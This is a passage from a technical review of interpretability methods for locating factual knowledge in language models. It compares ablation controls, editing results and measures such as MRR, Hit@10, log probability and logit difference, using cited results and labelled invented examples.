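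Comparing zeroing with replacement can show what a head contributes. For example, a relation head may promote languages in general after "The official language of France is". Zeroing its output removes this effect, while replacing it with the head's output for Brazil preserves it. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few relation heads, performance did not fall on average, and they concluded that these heads do not depend on the subject in any important way. If zeroing a head lowers the rank of "French" but a replacement from another country doesn't, the head contributes something common to all official languages rather than the fact about France.

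### Matched controls

An ablation also needs a control that is equally disruptive. Yu and Ananiadou compared their neurons with random ones, and Li and Subramani matched their random sets in size and type. Ideally, a control set is also spread across layers in the same way, because an early layer's output affects every later layer.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that models use to rate the quality of a text. Factual recall was not their main subject, but they also tested whether ablating these components would damage it. They used 300 incomplete statements based on PopQA and measured Hit@1, which is how often the first token of the answer ranked first. They zeroed the judging components and, for comparison, three random sets of the same size and type.

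| Model | Components zeroed | Intact model | Judging set zeroed | Random sets zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLP layers | 44.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLP layers | 62.7% | 5.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLP layers | 62.3% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLP layers | 60.3% | 49.7% | 62.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLP layers | 59.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |

Recall fell by 40 points in Qwen2.5-7B, but ablating random sets did just as much harm (last column), so the fall is little evidence that recall and judgment share the same components. The falls of 11 and 13 points in the Gemma models are smaller but more informative, because random ablation did no damage there.

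Feldhus and colleagues also ablated the three heads in Gemma-3-12B separately. Recall barely changed (60.0%), so the MLP layers must account for most of the loss. Yet the same ablation lowered scores on three MMLU subjects by 14 to 18 points. An experimenter who used only multiple-choice questions would have attributed factual knowledge to heads that barely affect recall.

The random control is not matched to the judging set by layer. Feldhus and colleagues drew the random components from anywhere outside the judging set, which lies mostly in the middle and late layers. A random set that includes one of the first layers may do far more harm than any set of later ones. This could explain why the scores for Qwen2.5-14B had a standard deviation of 17 points across random sets of only two MLP layers. For the same reason, the control may be too harsh for Qwen2.5-7B and could hide a real link with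 recall.

Matching layers is easy for heads, because an experimenter can pick another head in the same layer. It is harder for MLPs, because each layer has only one, so the nearest match is the MLP in the layer just before or after.

Three random sets are also too few for a firm conclusion. If the chosen set were no different from a random one, it would still do the most damage of the four a quarter of the time. Lowering that probability to 0.05 requires at least 19 random sets.

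### Location and editing

If ablation finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be a good way to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this and found that the layer identified by causal tracing did not predict the best layer to edit.

Many earlier studies, including Dai and colleagues', had used successful edits to confirm that they had located a fact. The 2023 paper argues that an edit at the identified location doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether another location would be better. Dai and colleagues' edits worked better than edits to random neurons, but this doesn't show that the neurons they chose were the best place to intervene.

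An edit can work at any point the answer passes through, so the layer where an edit succeeds might not be the layer that stores the fact. Suppose an early layer supplies "French" whenever a prompt is about the language of France. An editor could leave that layer alone and change a later one so that it adds a strong push towards "Spanish" for the same prompts. The model would then answer "Spanish", although the weights that supplied "French" had not changed.

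Chen and colleagues' neuron-guided erasure often failed on reworded questions, as one would expect if it had blocked only one route to the fact. Balogh later tried moving facts instead of editing them. For five pairs of countries, he copied the activations of the highest-scoring neurons from one country's prompt to the other's. The capital never moved with them, and its probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Five pairs are very few, but an effect that close to zero would be surprising if these neurons carried the capital.

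### Measuring the answer and the retrieved fact separately

A fall in the answer's rank can mean either that the model failed to retrieve the fact or that it retrieved the fact but failed to use it. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, therefore scored retrieval and use separately. They asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and recorded the residual stream at the end of the question.

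They built a reference for each of three continents by averaging the vectors for two countries from it. The differences between these averages define a plane, and a question's position on that plane indicates which continent the stream represents. For a question about Kenya compared with one about China, the two scores are

knowledge score = (distance to Asia)² − (distance to Africa)²

answer margin = log probability of "Africa" − log probability of "Asia"

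Wei and colleagues then took the difference between the vectors for Kenya and China and removed the part in the continent plane, along with another direction linked to choosing between listed items. The remainder still distinguishes the two countries but no longer contains the measured continent information, and they treat it as a signal of which country the question is about. At layer 32 they either deleted this signal, by moving it to the midpoint between the two countries, or reversed it, and they measured the knowledge score again after layer 36. As a control, they made eight random changes of the same length and subtracted the largest average loss among them. The intervals below come from resampling 24 pairs of countries.

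| Change at layer 32 | Score | Loss beyond the strongest control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | answer margin | 2.4 | 1.7 to 3.0 |
| Reversal | answer margin | 7.2 | 5.4 to 8.6 |
| Deletion | knowledge | 1,103 | −62 to 2,134 |
| Reversal | knowledge | 6,271 | 3,408 to 8,771 |

The answer margin and the knowledge score have different units, so only losses in the same score are comparable. Deletion clearly reduced the answer margin, but its effect on the represented continent was uncertain. This is roughly what one would expect if deletion disturbed the use of a fact more than the fact itself, but it does not prove that, because the interval for the knowledge score also allows a large loss. Layer 36 is also the model's last layer, so the experiment measured the represented continent just before the output and not while the model was forming it.

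A rank score would not have shown the effect of deletion on the two candidates. After deletion, the model still gave the correct continent a higher probability than the other country's continent in all 96 test questions. Reversal changed the order in 15 questions, and replacing the whole vector with the one from the other country's question changed it in all 96.

As with Gekhman and colleagues' probes, the model does not always use information that an experimenter can read. The signal identified the right country at every layer. Deleting it reduced the answer margin more than the controls did, but only from layer 28 onwards.

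Wei and colleagues changed the residual stream rather than the weights, so what they call "knowledge" is a fact the model has already begun to retrieve. The same two scores could rule out storage more easily than confirm it if they were applied to an ordinary ablation. If ablating a component lowers the rank of "Africa" while the stream still represents Africa as clearly as before, the model must have retrieved the fact without that component. If the representation disappears as well, the component may have stored the fact, or it may have passed on the word "Kenya" to the layers that stored it.

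## Ranks or probabilities as the sign of a lost fact

Wei and colleagues' deletion experiment reduced the correct continent's lead over the wrong one but never reversed their order. A researcher who measured rank would report no loss, while one who measured log probability would report clear damage. Whether a model is said to have lost a fact after an ablation can therefore depend on the measure used.

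### The case for ranks

A model that always outputs its top token will answer "French" as long as "French" ranks first, whether its probability is 90% or 30%. Judged by rank, the model has lost a fact only when the answer is no longer at or near the top. This argument fits Hit@1 best. Hit@10 and MRR also count answers near the top, which a model might still produce when it samples its output.

Ranks also change little when a model's overall confidence changes, as it does after ablating Stolfo and colleagues' entropy neurons. Someone using probabilities could mistake a loss of confidence on every prompt for the loss of many separate facts.

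Ranks also make models easier to compare. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which examines how models answer multiple-choice questions, points out that models often have different logit scales. A fall of 2 logits may therefore be large in one model and small in another, while a fall from first to fourth place means the same in both if they rank the same candidates.

Probability and rank are only loosely linked. A target with a probability above 1/11, or about 9%, must be in the top ten, but one with a lower probability may or may not be. All of Yu and Ananiadou's targets in GPT2-large began in the top ten, although their average probability was only 7.1%.

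### The case for probabilities and logits

A correct answer can keep its rank after losing most of its lead over a wrong one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) tests interventions meant to make a model complete a sentence with the wrong one of two names. The right name normally leads by about 3.5 logits, which makes it about 33 times as probable as the other. An intervention that cut this lead to 0.5 would remove 86% of it without changing which name ranks higher. The paper therefore uses the fraction of the lead lost as its main measure, rather than the share of predictions that change.

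Logits also make it easier to divide credit among components. Suppose four components each add 2 to the target's logit and don't change any other logit. Without them, the target has a probability of 0.2%.

| Components present | Probability of target | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.3 points |
| 2 | 9.9% | 8.4 points |
| 3 | 44.7% | 34.8 points |
| 4 | 85.7% | 41.0 points |

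The four components contribute equally to the target's logit, but how much each one raises the target's probability depends on how many of the others are already present. Ablating any one of them from the full set lowers the probability by 41 percentage points, so the drops from four separate ablations sum to 164 points, nearly twice the target's probability before ablation. The drops in logits sum to 8, which is the correct total. Logits add up this way only for direct contributions, since later layers may respond to an ablation.

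*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point, that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. It recommends continuous measures that are linear in the logits for exploratory work, where the researcher wants to give components partial credit. All-or-nothing measures such as accuracy can suit a later test of a specific claim, because the claim may be about whether the model gets the answer right. Hit@10 is also all-or-nothing. MRR has more steps, but it still changes only when the target token's rank changes.

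Log probability is nearly linear in the target's logit when the probability is low, but it flattens out near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) illustrates this with probabilities of 99% and 99.9999%, whose logs differ by only 0.01. It recommends log-odds instead:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, the two probabilities are 9.2 apart. A token's log-odds equal its logit lead over the rest of the vocabulary combined, so each component in the table adds exactly 2. An ablation that lowered "French" from 99.9999% to 99% would do a lot of damage, but the token's rank and log probability would barely show it.

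Another common measure, the logit difference, is the target's logit minus that of one chosen competitor, so it depends on which competitor is chosen. If an ablation raises "the" above both "French" and "Dutch", the difference between the two languages may not change, although "French" has lost first place. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports differences in probability, partly because other tokens can take up a disproportionate share of the probability. For tasks with several right answers, it adds up their probabilities and subtracts the total for the wrong ones. The same method would give a model credit for French, Dutch and German together on the Belgium prompt, so there would be no need to choose between raw and filtered ranks.

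### When the averages disagree

Yu and Ananiadou measured MRR, mean probability and mean log probability after each of their ablations. The measures mostly fell together, but not when the researchers zeroed neurons chosen without regard to the right answer, such as the ten with the largest coefficients or the ten with the largest product of coefficient and vector length.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | MRR | Mean probability | Mean log probability |
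|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | none | 0.361 | 7.1% | −3.15 |
| | largest coefficients | 0.439 | 8.6% | −3.10 |
| | largest products | 0.394 | 8.1% | −3.06 |
| Llama-7B | none | 0.551 | 21.5% | −2.24 |
| | largest coefficients | 0.529 | 22.9% | −2.35 |
| | largest products | 0.523 | 22.6% | −2.39 |

In GPT2-large, removing the neurons with the largest coefficients raised both MRR and mean probability by about a fifth. It raised the mean log probability by only 0.05, equivalent to multiplying every probability by 1.05. Removing the neurons with the largest products improved the mean log probability more, but removing those with the largest coefficients was better for MRR and mean probability.

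In Llama-7B, removing the neurons with the largest coefficients lowered MRR and the mean log probability but raised the mean probability. The ablation must therefore have raised the target's probability for some facts and lowered it for others. If all the probabilities had risen, their mean log would have risen too, and if all had fallen, their mean would have fallen.

Three invented facts are enough to reproduce the pattern.

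| | Probability before | Probability after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Fact B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1 | 2 |
| Fact C | 0.05 | 0.03 | 4 | 5 |
| **Mean probability or MRR** | **0.283** | **0.317** | **0.750** | **0.567** |

The mean probability rises because Fact A gains 20 points, while the other two facts lose 10 between them. Logs respond to proportional changes. Fact A's probability rises by a third, but each of the others falls by 40%, so the mean log probability drops from −1.71 to −1.95. Fact A's gain doesn't raise MRR, because Fact A was already ranked first, and most of the drop in MRR comes from Fact B.

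Something similar may have happened in Llama-7B, where MRR fell slightly, by as much as it would if about 140 of the 3,141 targets had dropped from first to second place. The averages alone do not show which facts gained and which lost, or whether the same facts account for all three changes.

MRR and log probability can also rank two methods of finding neurons in opposite orders. In Llama-7B, zeroing the neurons with the greatest increase in plain probability left an MRR of 0.345 and a mean log probability of −3.57. Zeroing those whose own output gave the target the highest log probability left 0.339 and −3.35. The second ablation did more damage by MRR but less by log probability. The differences are small and reported without confidence intervals, so they are a poor basis for preferring either method.

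### Knowledge neurons that change probabilities but few answers

The choice of measure also affects the case for knowledge neurons. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, using pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those".

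Editing these neurons had a large effect on probabilities. On their conference poster, Niu and colleagues give average changes of +316% for "this", −124% for "these", +208% for "that" and −158% for "those". The decreases exceed 100% because they divide each change by the smaller of the probabilities before and after editing. "This" became about four times as probable, and "these" lost 55% of its probability.

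Yet the model seldom changed its choice. On the main grammar test, the share of pairs in which BERT gave the correct word the higher probability fell from 100% to 94.8%. On three related tests it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. This may be because the two average changes together shift the ratio between "these" and "this" by a factor of about nine, or 2.2 logits, so "these" stays ahead wherever it started more than nine times as probable as "this". The figure is rough, since averages for separate words need not describe any one sentence.

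With two candidates, accuracy is Hit@1. MRR would have fallen only from 1 to 0.974, and Hit@10 could not have changed.

Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation of factual edits, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that information is concentrated in these neurons, but that the rest of the model determines the final output. They think MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. They also found that suppressing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. The neuron's effect seems to depend on which words usually occur together, not only on the grammatical rule.

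A defender of knowledge neurons could reply that one or two neurons may hold part of what the model needs, but not enough for their removal to overturn a large lead. They could also point out that ranks do drop when an ablation is large enough, as when Yu and Ananiadou removed 300 neurons, though the way those neurons were selected weakens this reply.

Grammar may also be unusually hard to damage. The plural noun "horses" is in BERT's input, so other components can use it to select the determiner. The prompt about France does not contain the information needed to complete it. If an edit fails to move the new answer into first place, that doesn't prove the old one is still there, since the edit has to suppress one answer and install another.

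These replies weaken the case for inferring from unchanged answers that no knowledge was stored. But Niu and colleagues' argument also rests on evidence other than small changes in accuracy. They tested ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of an MLP layer. On three relations, it made GPT-2 XL give the new answer in at least 96% of cases, but the change often failed to carry over to reversed statements or synonyms. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This example is a harsh test, because Italy remains a correct answer. Still, the general result shows that a new answer ranked first on one prompt does not establish that the model's knowledge has changed.

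### How the measure changes which components look important

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared measures on the same interventions. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", replaced the subject with a similar one such as the Colosseum, and restored the original output of five neighbouring MLP layers at one position at a time. They measured how much this recovered the answer "Paris", using either its probability or the difference between its logit and that of "Rome".

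Earlier work concluded that MLP layers recall facts mainly at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at that token with the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

| Change to the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Corrupted with random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token looks far more important when the subject is replaced with another and the effect is measured by probability. When the effect is measured by logit difference, the last token's advantage is small with a replacement subject and disappears with noise. The curve that converts logits into probabilities may explain part of this. If "Paris" starts at 1%, restoring 2 logits adds about 6 percentage points and restoring 4 adds about 34. A place with twice the effect on the logit can therefore appear nearly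 six times as important.

Measuring by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the task of choosing between two names, GPT-2 Small has two attention heads known to lower the right name's score. Zhang and Nanda restored each head's output in turn and counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Both heads met this threshold when the effect was measured by logit difference, but one missed it when the effect was measured by probability, scoring −0.022 when it needed −0.027. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 before the restoration, so no head could have lowered it by more than 0.03.

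The same problem arises in an ablation when the target starts with a low probability. An answer at 0.1% can lose at most 0.1 percentage points, even if it falls from rank 40 to rank 4,000. Hit@10 and reciprocal rank also change little this far down the list, so log probabilities or logits are better measures for facts the model hardly recalls.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it cancels the effect of a head that promotes all names equally. In factual recall, the logit difference between "French" and "Dutch" is similarly unaffected by a component that promotes every language equally. This helps researchers looking for the components specific to France but hinders those looking for everything the model needs to produce the answer, because without that component the model might rank "the" above "French".

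Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found a similar discrepancy in newer multilingual models. In EuroLLM, attention at the subject's last token seemed more important than the MLP layers at the end of the prompt when measured by probability, but not when measured by logits. They based their main conclusions on logits because, they argued, probability overestimates the effect of some tokens. Without an independent measure of importance, the results show only that the two measures disagree.

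Switching from ranks to log probability doesn't settle whether a component handles facts. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) zeroed groups of neighbouring MLP layers and measured how far the answer's log probability fell. It fell most when they zeroed layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20–26 in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They then measured the same fall for each word the models generated. It was close to zero for words such as "the" and larger for names and numbers.

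But unusually large falls were more common for false statements than for true ones. A large fall therefore shows that the model relied on those layers for a word, but not that it had learned the fact correctly. A study that scores only right answers would miss this, whichever measure it used. Running the same ablation on questions the model confidently gets wrong would show whether the layers support wrong answers just as much.

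### A worked report on 100 facts

Of the two measures, Yu and Ananiadou reported only MRR for their ablations, and Yao and colleagues reported only Hit@10 for their circuits. Reporting both takes little extra space, and a table of rank changes makes the two much easier to interpret.

In the following invented example, an experimenter chooses a set of components using one group of facts, then tests the effect of ablating them on 100 other facts, including some whose targets the model ranks low even before the ablation. To keep the arithmetic simple, all targets ranked from 2 to 10 are at rank 4, those from 11 to 100 are at rank 25, and those beyond 100 are at rank 400.

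| Rank before | After: 1 | After: 2–10 | After: 11–100 | After: beyond 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| 2–10 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| 11–100 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 20 |
| Beyond 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | **24** | **34** | **27** | **15** | **100** |

The experimenter also ablates 19 random sets matched to the chosen one in size, type and layer. The next table includes the random set with the median fall in MRR. Each change has a 95% interval calculated from the paired differences.

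| | Hit@10 | MRR | Mean log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.70 | 0.483 | −3.20 |
| Chosen set ablated | 0.58 | 0.336 | −4.14 |
| Change | −0.12 (−0.20 to −0.04) | −0.147 (−0.213 to −0.082) | −0.94 (−1.18 to −0.71) |
| Random set ablated | 0.69 | 0.473 | −3.26 |
| Change | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.02) | −0.010 (−0.044 to 0.024) | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.02) |

Hit@10 falls by 0.12 because 14 targets leave the top ten and two enter it (p = 0.004 by McNemar's test). Another 14 targets fall from first place but stay in the top ten, so they do not affect the score. If the experimenter had kept only the 70 facts that began in the top ten, the same ablation would have lowered Hit@10 from 1.00 to 0.80.

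MRR falls mainly because 18 targets lose first place. Together they lower it by 0.143, close to the whole net change. The five targets that drop from rank 25 to rank 400 lower it by only 0.002, and a reader would not know about them without the table of rank changes.

Log probability can also show changes in targets whose rank stays the same. Suppose the 22 targets that stay first lose 0.40 in log probability on average, so each typically keeps about two thirds of its probability. When the random set is ablated instead, 37 targets stay first and lose only 0.02. The chosen components therefore also supported answers that survived the ablation. But if the model loses as much confidence in its top token on ordinary text, the loss may be a general fall in confidence, so the experimenter should also measure confidence on ordinary text.

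If the worst of the 19 random sets lowers MRR by 0.05, the chosen set does more harm than any of them, which just reaches the 0.05 significance level.

It also helps to report a count of the tokens that replaced the right answers. If words such as "the" and "a" took first place from 12 of the 18 targets that lost it, the experimenter should rank those 12 again among answers of the right type.
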